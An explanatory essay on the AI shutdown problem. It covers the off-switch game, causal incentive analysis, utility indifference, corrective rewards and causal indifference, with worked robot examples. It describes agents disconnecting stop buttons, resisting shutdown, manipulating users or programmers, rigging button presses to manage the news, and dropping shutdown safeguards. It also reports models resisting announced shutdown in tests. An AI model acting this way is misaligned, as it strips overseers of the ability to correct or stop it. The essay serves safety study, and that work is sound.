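# Utility indifference and counterfactual oracles as precursors of path-specific objectives

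## Why an agent tries to influence a variable, and how causal models describe it

In decision theory, an agent has a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. An artificial agent of this kind may act on things its designers want left alone, such as its off switch or its users' opinions, because changing them raises its expected utility. Researchers have proposed several designs that remove this incentive, so that nobody has to forbid such behaviour case by case. Utility indifference corrects the utility function so that the agent values shutdown and continued operation equally. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that earns reward for accuracy only when nobody sees its answer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*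 (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that excludes the part of an action's effect that runs through one chosen variable. All of these designs change how an action's effects count towards utility, and causal models can describe the change precisely.

### Shutdown and persuasion as means

A robot whose task is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this argument as a simple game. The robot can carry out its plan at once, for a utility of U_a, switch itself off, for a utility of 0, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to press the switch. Suppose the robot models the human as letting the plan go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever the plan is worth. Waiting then has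 expected utility pU_a, which never exceeds the larger of U_a and 0. If U_a is positive and p is below 1, the robot does better by bypassing the switch and carrying out the plan at once.

The game is mainly meant to show an exception. If the robot is unsure what the human wants, and the human presses the switch exactly when the plan would do harm, the robot benefits from leaving the switch working, because a press carries information about what the human wants. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the human. Acting at once yields 0 on average, while waiting yields 5, because the human blocks the plan when it is worth −10. The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of its objective or the human becomes less reliable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off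 switch.

An agent can influence a person as a means to its objective, just as it can influence a switch. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a chatbot whose objective is the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can increase that time by steering the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or by opening a new chat window when they do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports similar behaviour in training. Language models optimised for approval from simulated users reliably learned manipulative tactics. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

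Researchers dispute how widely the shutdown argument applies. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite theoretical arguments that self-preservation is a near-universal consequence of goal-directed optimisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that survival can serve one of them while damaging the whole set. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about the harm should respond to it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose analysis *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses, puts the odds that an agent with randomly selected desires will act to promote its own survival at no better than even. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in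 the related claim that agents will pursue power, but doubts that it predicts much unless one knows the agent's final goals. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad reports, found that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted an announced shutdown during a set of maths problems 88% to 95% of the time, though an instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5.

The sceptics' objections concern which goals real systems will have. They do not refute the conditional claim that if being stopped would reduce an agent's utility, and the agent can prevent it with little loss of utility, then maximising expected utility means preventing it.

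### A robot with a stop button

Suppose a robot produces 10 units if it keeps running and 0 if a button stops it. A working button stops the robot with probability 0.4. The robot can leave the button alone, disconnect it (which reduces its output by 1), or save its work first, in which case it produces 8 units if it keeps running and 6 if the button stops it.

| Action | Value if it runs on | Value if it stops | Probability of a stop | Expected value |
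|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Disconnect the button | 9 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Save work first | 8 | 6 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

A plain maximiser disconnects the button. Saving the work comes second, at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, although most designers would presumably prefer it, since it prepares for a stop without making one less likely. The payoffs include no term for survival. The preference for disconnection depends on how much disconnecting reduces the payoff and how likely a stop is. It would disappear if the reduction were more than 2.8, or if a working button stopped the robot less than one time in ten.

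The −1 in the table is the value for the case where the robot disconnects the button and the button stops it anyway. This case never happens, so the plain maximiser gives it no weight. Causal models still need a value for it, because they also cover situations in which someone sets a variable from outside.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. The robot's graph has three nodes: the action A, the stop M (1 if the robot stops, 0 if it keeps running) and the utility U. Arrows go from A to M, from M to U, and directly from A to U. The direct arrow from A to U is there because disconnecting and saving lower the utility whatever happens to the button. M is a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome.

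A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. In the version that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, all randomness sits in background variables, and every other variable is an exact function of its direct causes and its own background variable. For the robot, let ε be 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The equations are then:

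M = ε if the robot leaves the button alone or saves its work, and M = 0 if it disconnects the button

U = the entry in the table for A and M

The do-operator represents an intervention. Applying do(M = 1) replaces the equation for M with the constant 1 and keeps the other equations. This differs from learning that M is 1. Someone who learns that the robot has stopped can infer that it did not disconnect the button, but forcing it to stop from outside reveals nothing about what it did earlier. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, draws the same distinction with an optional study programme. Students who choose the programme may do more homework because they were keener to begin with, so comparing them with other students mixes the programme's effect with that of their motivation. Assigning students at random prevents this.

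M(a) is the value that M would take under do(A = a), and U(a, m) is the utility under do(A = a, M = m). U(a) is the utility when the robot takes action a and the button responds as it normally would. A nested counterfactual puts one of these expressions inside another. For example, U(a, M(a′)) is the utility if the robot takes action a while the button behaves as it would have under a different action a′.

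For example, U(disconnect, M(leave)) combines a disconnected button with the stops that a working button would have produced. It equals 9 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 5. No single run of the robot could produce this combination, but it is well defined because both parts of the calculation use the same ε.

### Two kinds of direct effect

The total effect of an action a, relative to a default action a₀, is E[U(a)] − E[U(a₀)], where E is the expected value. If the default is to leave the button alone, disconnecting it has a total effect of 9 − 6 = 3. Part of that effect runs through the mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two ways of isolating the rest.

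The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to one fixed value m for both actions:

CDE(m) = E[U(a, m)] − E[U(a₀, m)]

The natural direct effect lets the mediator keep, in each case, the value it would have had under the default action:

NDE = E[U(a, M(a₀))] − E[U(a₀, M(a₀))]

For disconnection, the controlled direct effect is −1 at either value of M, which is the penalty for doing the work. For saving, it is −2 if M is 0 and the robot keeps running, and +6 if M is 1 and the robot stops. The natural direct effect averages these values, weighted by the probabilities of M under the default action, which gives 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 for saving and −1 for disconnection. Pearl derives this weighted average for simple models in which no hidden common cause links the variables.

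Disconnecting the button therefore has a total effect of 3 and a natural direct effect of −1. If we hold the action at leaving the button alone but give M the value it would have had under disconnection, expected utility rises from 6 to 10, so the natural indirect effect is 4. The robot gains from disconnection only through the button. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect here because disconnecting lowers utility by 1 whether or not the robot stops. They may not sum to it in models where the action and the mediator interact.

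Pearl shows how much natural and controlled direct effects can differ, using the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because it is measured at the aspirin dose the patient would take without the drug, which is none. Its controlled direct effect is positive when the aspirin dose is fixed above zero, regardless of what the patient would normally take.

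The natural effect is also harder to measure. An experimenter can estimate a controlled direct effect by assigning both the drug and the aspirin at random. For the natural effect, the experimenter would have to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken without treatment, and the same patient cannot be in both groups. Pearl shows that the natural effect can still be estimated under suitable assumptions about the causal graph. In the robot's case the equations are known, so both effects can be calculated. Estimating the natural effect is harder for a designer who has data but no trustworthy model.

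### When a variable is worth influencing

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two special kinds of node, one for the agent's decision and one for its utility. Adding equations turns it into a structural causal influence model. The decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes. An optimal policy maximises expected utility.

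Everitt and colleagues use this model to define an instrumental control incentive, or incentive to influence a variable. Keep the agent's optimal action a*, but give a variable X the value it would have had under some other action a′. The agent has an incentive to influence X if, under every optimal policy, expected utility changes:

E[U(a*, X(a′))] ≠ E[U(a*)]

When the agent observes something before it acts, both expectations are conditional on the observation. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) roughly interprets the inequality to mean that the agent could gain from controlling X, or would be worse off if it lost control of X.

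For the robot, a* is disconnecting the button. Expected utility falls from 9 to 5 if M takes the value it would have had had the robot left the button alone, so the robot has an incentive to influence the stop.

An agent can have an incentive in this sense without trying to act on it. If the penalty for disconnecting the button rises from 1 to 5, disconnecting is worth 5, leaving the button alone is worth 6, and saving its work is worth 7.2, so the robot saves its work. The incentive remains, because saving would be worth 8 if M took the value it has under disconnection. The large penalty deters the robot from disconnecting the button, but it could disable the button if it had a way to do so with a smaller penalty. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention more narrowly, by the reasons behind the policy the agent actually follows. On this definition,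 the robot that saves its work does not intend to prevent a stop.

Neither definition includes side effects. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. Bob would have lit the fire even if the car had been certain to burn anyway, so destroying it was not a means to his goal, however predictable it was. An agent can therefore change a variable, even harmfully, without having an incentive to influence it.

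The diagram alone often shows whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to influence X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent can't change X, and if no path leads from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. In both cases the two expectations in the definition are equal. Conversely, they show that whenever a path runs from the decision through X to utility, one can choose equations that produce the incentive. Whether a particular agent has the incentive therefore depends on the equations as well as the path. For example, the robot would have no incentive from the path in its diagram if its payoffs were the same whether or not it stopped.

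The test can also guide a redesign. In a recommender system that maximises clicks, one path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by making opinions more extreme and clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path through changed opinions but keeps the incentive to find appealing posts. But if the separate model learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, the influence returns through its training data.

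*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts how other researchers have applied structural causal influence models and their multi-agent extensions to deception, manipulation and reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function. In all these uses, the path test needs a correct graph, because a missing arrow can hide an incentive. The test also doesn't measure an incentive's strength, so an incentive worth a thousandth of a unit looks the same in a diagram as the robot's incentive, which is worth 4. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are difficult to draw.

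## Utility indifference to shutdown

A penalty for disconnecting the button can deter the robot, but it does not remove the robot's incentive to avoid shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises this objection to penalties in general. If an agent would gain from misleading its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for methods the penalty does not cover. Utility indifference is meant to remove the gain by making shutting down and continuing to run equally valuable to the agent.

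### Armstrong's correction

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI could seize the explosives or overpower the guard. It would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up as much as a successful rebellion, but nobody knows how much it values a successful rebellion. Armstrong's correction does not require that knowledge. It works on any utility function u that the designers can read and change, even if they do not understand it.

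Let X be a chance event that sets off the explosives, almost certainly, if X = 1 and not if X = 0. Armstrong sorts the possible worlds into groups, putting two worlds in the same group E if they have the same history up to X. Each group splits into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by probability. The corrected utility v of a world ω is then:

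v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1

v(ω) = u(ω) otherwise

Suppose that, after some history, the worlds with an explosion have an average utility of 2 and those without one average 10. The correction adds 8 to every world with an explosion, so a utility of 3 becomes 11 and a utility of 1 becomes 9. The worlds with an explosion now also average 10, and the agent still ranks them in the same order.

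The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which equals U(E₀), the average of v over E₀. Evidence the agent gets before X can't make these averages differ, because the worlds in a group look alike until then, and so the evidence rules out the whole group or none of it. The two averages therefore stay equal in every group that remains possible, and changing the probability of X = 1 doesn't change expected utility.

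U(E₁) and U(E₀) condition on the value of X rather than intervening on it. In this set-up, conditioning and intervening give the same result because X is independent of everything before it, so learning its value provides no information about the past.

Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. The probabilities of a quantum measurement's outcomes stay constant, and the agent cannot work out the result beforehand. If the agent learned in advance that X = 0 was impossible, U(E₀) would be an average over worlds with total probability zero. Computing it would mean dividing zero by zero, so the correction would be undefined for the worlds that were still possible.

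Indifference changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs accurate. An alternative that might seem simpler is to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press its off button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, rejects this because "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and because giving a very capable system false beliefs could have unpredictable effects.

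### Compensation for a press

Soares, Armstrong and colleagues adapt the method to a shutdown button that people press for their own reasons. In their model, the agent takes an action a, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. It has a normal utility function U_N for its task and a shutdown utility function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want an agent that combines the two functions to shut down after a press, have no incentive to prevent or cause one, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise maximise U_N.

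The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to apply U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is, but someone then has to choose how much a shutdown is worth. Suppose the robot from the previous section receives a reward c instead of 0 if it leaves the button alone and the button then stops it. Leaving the button alone is then worth 6 + 0.4c, and disconnecting it is still worth 9, so the robot disconnects it if c is below 7.5. The robot presses the button itself if c is above 10 and it can do so without losing any reward. Setting c to 9 would avoid both problems, but if the robot's output doubled to 20, leaving the button alone would be worth 15.6 and disconnecting it 19, so the robot would disconnect it. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general, and *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* stresses that their results follow from ordinary expected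 utility maximisation.

The compensation therefore has to vary with the agent's prospects. Writing M = 1 for a press and M = 0 for no press, Soares and colleagues add this term to U_S whenever a press occurs:

f(a) = E[U_N | M = 0; a] − E[U_S | M = 1; a]

The term f gives the agent the first expectation, which is the utility it would have expected without a press, and subtracts the second, which is the utility it expects from shutting down. Since f depends only on the earlier action, it doesn't change which final action is best after a press, so the agent shuts down.

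The agent expects utility E[U_N | M = 0; a] with no press and the same amount, E[U_S | M = 1; a] + f(a), with a press. The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect its expected utility, and the agent picks its first action to maximise E[U_N | M = 0; a]. In a longer interaction, f must be defined for every partial history.

Both expectations in f condition on M rather than intervene on it. The difference matters because a button press, unlike Armstrong's X, can depend on the agent's action and on other things the agent cares about.

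For the robot, M = 1 means that the button stops it, and the two columns of values in the earlier table give U_N and U_S.

| Action | Value if it runs on | Value if it stops | Compensation | Corrected value if it stops | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Disconnect the button | 9 | −1 | undefined | never applies | 9 |
| Save work first | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

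The robot now leaves the button alone. It has no incentive, in the sense of the previous section, to influence the stop, because its utility is 10 whether or not the stop occurs. But saving its work now ranks last instead of second, because saving loses 2 units if the robot keeps running, and the compensation cancels the 6 units it gains if the robot stops.

The undefined entry is Armstrong's zero-over-zero problem again. A disconnected button never stops the robot, so there is no conditional expectation given a stop. This is harmless here because the robot would never receive the compensation. Carey and Everitt avoid such cases by assuming that every instruction has a positive probability under every policy.

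### Corrective rewards and interruptible learners

A designer may want to change an agent's goal rather than shut it down. Armstrong's 2015 paper applies indifference to this case. An agent that switches from utility u to utility v gains what it expected from u if a chance event blocked the switch, and loses what it expects from v if the switch goes through. Both expectations are conditional on that event.

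Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, develop a version for agents that maximise a reward R up to time t and a different reward R′ afterwards. Just after t the agent receives a corrective reward:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

Here h is the history so far, V*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect from R from h onward, and V(R′, π, h) is what it expects from R′ under its own policy π. Both terms start from the history that actually occurred and differ in the goal the agent pursues from there. Neither term conditions on a press or intervenes on one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ after it.

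Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. It gets one point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, judging age by looks is right two times in three, and a human checks 1% of visitors and penalises the robot for mistakes. Judging by looks earns the robot 149/300 on average, or about 0.50, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so it gives everyone a wristband. The corrective reward cancels the reward from drinks when the robot chooses whom to give a wristband, so only the penalties affect that choice. They average 1/300 for judging by looks and 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband, so the robot judges by looks. It still serves anyone with a wristband later.

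Laurent Orseau and Armstrong used a similar idea in 2016 for agents that learn by trial and error while an operator sometimes overrides their actions. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that an agent that expects rewards from a sequence of actions may learn to disable the red button that cuts the sequence short. An agent is safely interruptible if it doesn't learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

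Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning estimates an action's value using the best action available at the next step, even if an operator prevents the agent from taking it, so an interruption does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually comes next. Suppose the agent would have taken an action worth 10, but the operator forces one worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the interruption makes Sarsa's new estimate 1 lower than it would otherwise be. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that a corrective reward exactly offsets this difference, and that Q-learning needs no correction.

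*Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that this result won't carry over to more capable systems. Q-learning is interruptible because it can't represent the possibility of an interruption. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that understands how being switched off affects its goals, and an agent that can rewrite its own code might remove the correction. Orseau and Armstrong's result covers agents with neither ability.

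### Acting as if no press will come

Until it learns whether a press has occurred, an agent that maximises E[U_N | M = 0; a] behaves exactly like one that maximises U_N and is certain that no press will come. It may correctly believe that a press has a probability of 0.4 and still give that possibility no weight in its plans, just as someone fully insured against fire may stop caring about smoke alarms.

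This is why the robot doesn't save its work. The same disregard leads it to accept bad bets. Suppose someone offers the robot a bet in which it gains 1 unit if it keeps running and loses 100 if the button stops it. The bet loses 39.4 units on average, but the corrected robot accepts it because the compensation after a stop makes up for the 100 units lost.

Carey and Everitt work out when utility indifference is nevertheless good enough. They assume that:

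- an agent planning for no shutdown leaves its overseer able to recognise when a shutdown is needed;
- whatever the agent did earlier, it can still obey;
- shutting it down does no harm on average;
- every instruction has a positive probability.

Given a large enough penalty for disobedience, the agent then benefits the user and shuts down whenever it is instructed to. The second assumption excludes the most worrying case, in which an agent that plans for no shutdown makes shutdown impossible. Even with all four assumptions, the guarantee covers only instructions the agent actually receives, not what it would do if someone intervened to give an instruction it would not otherwise have received.

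### Managing the news

Conditioning on no press also gives the agent a way to make its prospects look better. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, the coin is fair whether or not anyone presses the button, and the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | M = 0; arm] = 10. After tails, the compensation makes the shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin and switches the agent off half the time.

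The same calculation can make an agent overvalue a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs 1 unit and has a one in ten million chance of winning a million, so buying it loses 0.9 on average. An agent that also builds a device to press its button unless the ticket wins will value the purchase at 999,999. Arbital calls such a device an "improbability drive", and Armstrong and O'Rourke refer readers to a 2014 analysis of the problem by Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*.

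The agent could also do more harmful things than build gadgets. If its programmers tend to switch it off when it receives what it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers. If it cannot reach the shutdown button, it may commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that someone else presses the button. Soares and colleagues compare this to the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would indicate about the world. Lewis said the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

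The arm also restores the incentive that the correction was supposed to remove. With the arm, the agent's corrected utility averages 10. It would average 5 if the button behaved as it would have without the arm, staying unpressed after tails, so the agent has an incentive to influence the press. Carey and Everitt cite proofs that indifference methods remove this incentive, but their diagram of utility indifference fixes the instruction by intervention. Conditioning and intervening give different values in the coin example, though they give the same values in the robot example because nothing besides the robot's action links the stop to its utility.

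Giving fixed weights to the outcomes with and without a button press wouldn't solve the problem. Arbital describes an agent that always gives 75% weight to its prospects if the shutdown button isn't pressed and 25% to its prospects if it is, whatever the real probabilities. This agent can't gain by changing the overall probability of a press. But if an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then never hits in the cases without a press, which still get 75% of the weight.

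Soares and colleagues suggest replacing conditioning with counterfactual reasoning, but they don't work out how. If something outside the agent's control held the button unpressed, the coin would still be fair, and the arm would be worth no more than watching. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward would also avoid the trick in this example, because it starts from the history that occurred. After tails, it would give the agent what it could still expect given tails, which is 0.

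### Successors and deleted corrections

The compensation also leaves the agent indifferent to whether it will be able to shut down properly. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent on a building site, writing the software that will control the heavy machinery. It could design the machines to halt safely when someone presses the button, but it won't if that takes even a moment's extra work. Suppose the extra work would lower U_N by 0.001, and machines that ignore the button would lower U_S by 1,000 after a press. Leaving the feature out lowers what the agent expects from shutting down by 1,000, so the compensation for a press rises by 1,000, plus the 0.001 gained by skipping the work. The agent's corrected utility is therefore higher without the feature, even if the button is pressed and the machines keep running.

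Arbital traces this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, because anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation. Alternatively, the agent could apply today's compensation to all its future choices. It would then disagree with its future self, which will use a different figure, and would have a reason to change how that future self decides.

Soares and colleagues think this failure is harder to fix than managing the news, because it follows from what they asked for. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press will not give up any U_N to preserve its shutdown behaviour. To preserve it, the agent must sacrifice some performance at its normal task, and someone has to decide how much. "As much as necessary" would be a poor answer, since the agent might then use vast resources checking repeatedly that it could still shut down.

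They write that Armstrong's version avoids the successor failure but makes the agent act as if it had incorrect beliefs. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong is less confident. He concedes that the agent might not maintain the machinery for updating its values, or might create subagents without it, and suggests only that a small tweak may help. He also grants that an indifferent agent may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials, so indifference has to be combined with more active measures.

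A reader's comment on Arbital's article objects that indifference treats only a symptom. The commenter argues that a corrigible agent, one that cooperates with attempts to correct it, should do so out of something like intellectual humility, and that uncertainty about its own goals might produce the right behaviour without a balancing term. Soares and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what produces satisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being switched off to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty is only about how to achieve a goal that the programmers specified wrongly.

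The correction itself is equally easy to lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent which deleted its corrective reward C would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal:

C = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε)V(R′, π, h)

With a small positive ε, they expect C to be more stable and the agent to go on behaving as intended. But the agent keeps a fraction ε of whatever it expects from the new goal, which restores some of the original incentive. In the wristband example, giving everyone a wristband adds 0.495 to the expected income from drinks and 1/600 to the expected penalties, so the robot does this again once ε exceeds about 0.0034. How small ε must be depends on how much the agent could gain from manipulation, which the designers may not know.

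Armstrong had anticipated part of this problem in his 2010 report. He expected a self-improving AI to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but warned that this was not guaranteed. The AI might also raise the value of rebelling in worlds where X never happens, which the correction does not affect.

### What Thornley's theorems imply

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that explain why designers need a shifting correction, and that cover a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers. The first concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, most of them modest requirements such as consistent preferences and thinking one step ahead, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers a press.

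The natural response is to build an agent with no preference either way. The second theorem shows that an agent can rarely lack a preference if it can compare all its options and its preferences are transitive. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, ended by a shutdown, or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. For example, if it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run.

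According to the third theorem, more patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. Under mild assumptions, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Less patient agents will give up less, but an agent with no patience at all would be of little use.

All three theorems assume that an agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Thornley calls this Option Set Independence and notes that agents with Armstrong's correcting term violate it. For example, if the robot could have produced 10 units by continuing to run, the compensation makes being stopped with nothing produced worth 10, and the robot prefers that to a guaranteed 7. If it could have produced only 5, the same stop is worth 5, and the robot prefers the 7. The theorems therefore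 don't apply to indifference, because the value of a shutdown depends on the robot's other prospects. Thornley thinks this approach "shows some promise" but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley is exploring a different way around the theorems, in which designers train agents to have no preference between some pairs of options without being indifferent between them.

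## Causal indifference and events the agent cannot rig

Causal indifference is an attempt to work out the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested as a remedy for managing the news. It scores an action by what would happen if something outside the agent's control set the button. Carey and Everitt trace the idea to a 2016 description by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor.

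As before, M = 1 is a press, M = 0 is no press, U_N is the agent's normal utility function and U_S its shutdown utility function. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

q E[U_N | do(M = 0); a] + (1 − q) E[U_S | do(M = 1); a]

where q is a weight between 0 and 1. If q is fixed, the actual probability of a press appears nowhere in the formula, and the agent gains nothing by changing it. Nor does it gain from building the arm that presses the button after tails, since an outside intervention on the button leaves the coin fair.

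For the robot with the stop button, q = 0.6 gives these scores:

| Action | Value if the button is held up | Value if the button is held down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Disconnect the button | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Save work first | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |

The robot saves its work, the option that utility indifference ranked last. For any q, disconnecting the button scores 1 less than leaving it alone. Saving scores highest when q is below 0.75. Above that, a stop has too little weight to justify losing 2 units of output. Someone has to choose q, and that choice determines how much ordinary performance the agent gives up to prepare for a shutdown.

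The agent on the building site also behaves better. Making the machines halt safely lowers U_N by 0.001 but prevents a loss of 1,000 in U_S after a press. With q = 0.5, the net gain is almost 500, and no compensation term cancels it, so the agent does the extra work.

### Taylor's three-sided die

Taylor showed that an ordinary utility function can imitate the intervention with the help of a rare random event. Someone rolls a three-sided die X, which lands on a with a very small probability ε, on b with the same probability, and on a blank side otherwise. If it lands on a, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. If it lands on b, a hidden mechanism pushes the button down. After a blank, the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button goes down, but it cannot see the die. Its utility is

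U = q[X = a]U_N + (1 − q)[X = b]U_S

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

After a blank, the agent's utility is 0 whatever it does. If ε is 0.001, this happens 99.8% of the time, and the agent makes all its choices for the sake of the remaining 0.2%. In those cases a mechanism controls the button, so pressing it or guarding it achieves nothing. Because the roll is independent of everything before it, conditioning on the result is the same as intervening, as it was with Armstrong's quantum measurement. The expected utility is roughly

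ε(q E[U_N | do(M = 0)] + (1 − q) E[U_S | do(M = 1)])

and the factor ε does not affect which action is best.

The agent still obeys a real press. When the button goes down, the agent can rule out a, and only b could still give it any utility. It therefore maximises U_S, even though a person almost certainly pressed the button. Before it learns the state of the button, it pursues a mixture of the two goals. Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows which goal applies.

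With q very close to 1, the agent plans almost entirely for continued operation, much like an agent with utility indifference. Another option is to set q to the actual probability that nobody presses the button. That probability depends on what the agent does, so the agent's policy and q have to be consistent with each other. Taylor and Chris Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, call a policy π optimal if no other policy π′ scores higher on

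v_π(π′) = Σ_m P(M = m | π) E[U | do(M = m), π′]

Under causal indifference, the agent takes the probability of a button press from the policy it actually follows, and compares alternatives as if that probability could not change. Such a policy has been shown always to exist if the agent can randomise.

It can perform badly, though. In one of their examples, an agent has ten steps in which to make paperclips, and a person presses the button once it has made eight. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if the button is not pressed, and the number of steps it spends shut down if it is. A commenter worked out that the agent has a 5/9 chance of making paperclips until the press and a 4/9 chance of shutting down at the start. If the probability of a press were 5/9 whatever the agent did, both choices would have an expected utility of 50/9, or about 5.6. But the button is pressed if and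 only if the agent keeps working, so its actual expected utility is 10/9, or about 1.1, compared with the 7 it would get by making seven paperclips and stopping.

In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong instead proposed taking the probability of a press from a fixed reference distribution over actions. This avoids the circularity, but the reference may be a poor guide to what the agent does. A commenter gives the example of a reference policy of random actions, under which nobody ever presses the button. The agent would then be sure that no press was coming and would put no effort into checking for one. Updating the probability as the agent acts would help, but the agent might then rewrite itself to stop the updates. Another comment, from three years later, points out that Armstrong's formula still conditions on the press, so an agent could manage the news by entering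 a lottery and having the button pressed if it lost.

### Bad bets, resistance and warning signs

One of Taylor's two objections to the design concerns bets. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent cannot affect an event's probability and its reward is constant whenever the event occurs, it behaves exactly as if it were certain the event would not occur. Taylor's agent therefore acts as if the die never lands on a blank, and so as if the button's position did not depend on whether anyone pushes it.

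Suppose people push the button with probability 0.4, and someone offers the agent a bet. The agent wins 2 units if the button's position doesn't match what people did, and loses 1 if it does. In reality it almost always matches, so the agent loses nearly 1 unit on average. With q = 0.5, the agent gives equal weight to a blocked button, which fails to match with probability 0.4, and a forced one, which fails to match with probability 0.6, so it evaluates the bet as if a mismatch had probability 0.5. If units count equally towards both goals, the bet looks worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent accepts it. Anyone with ordinary beliefs could repeatedly win units from the agent this way.

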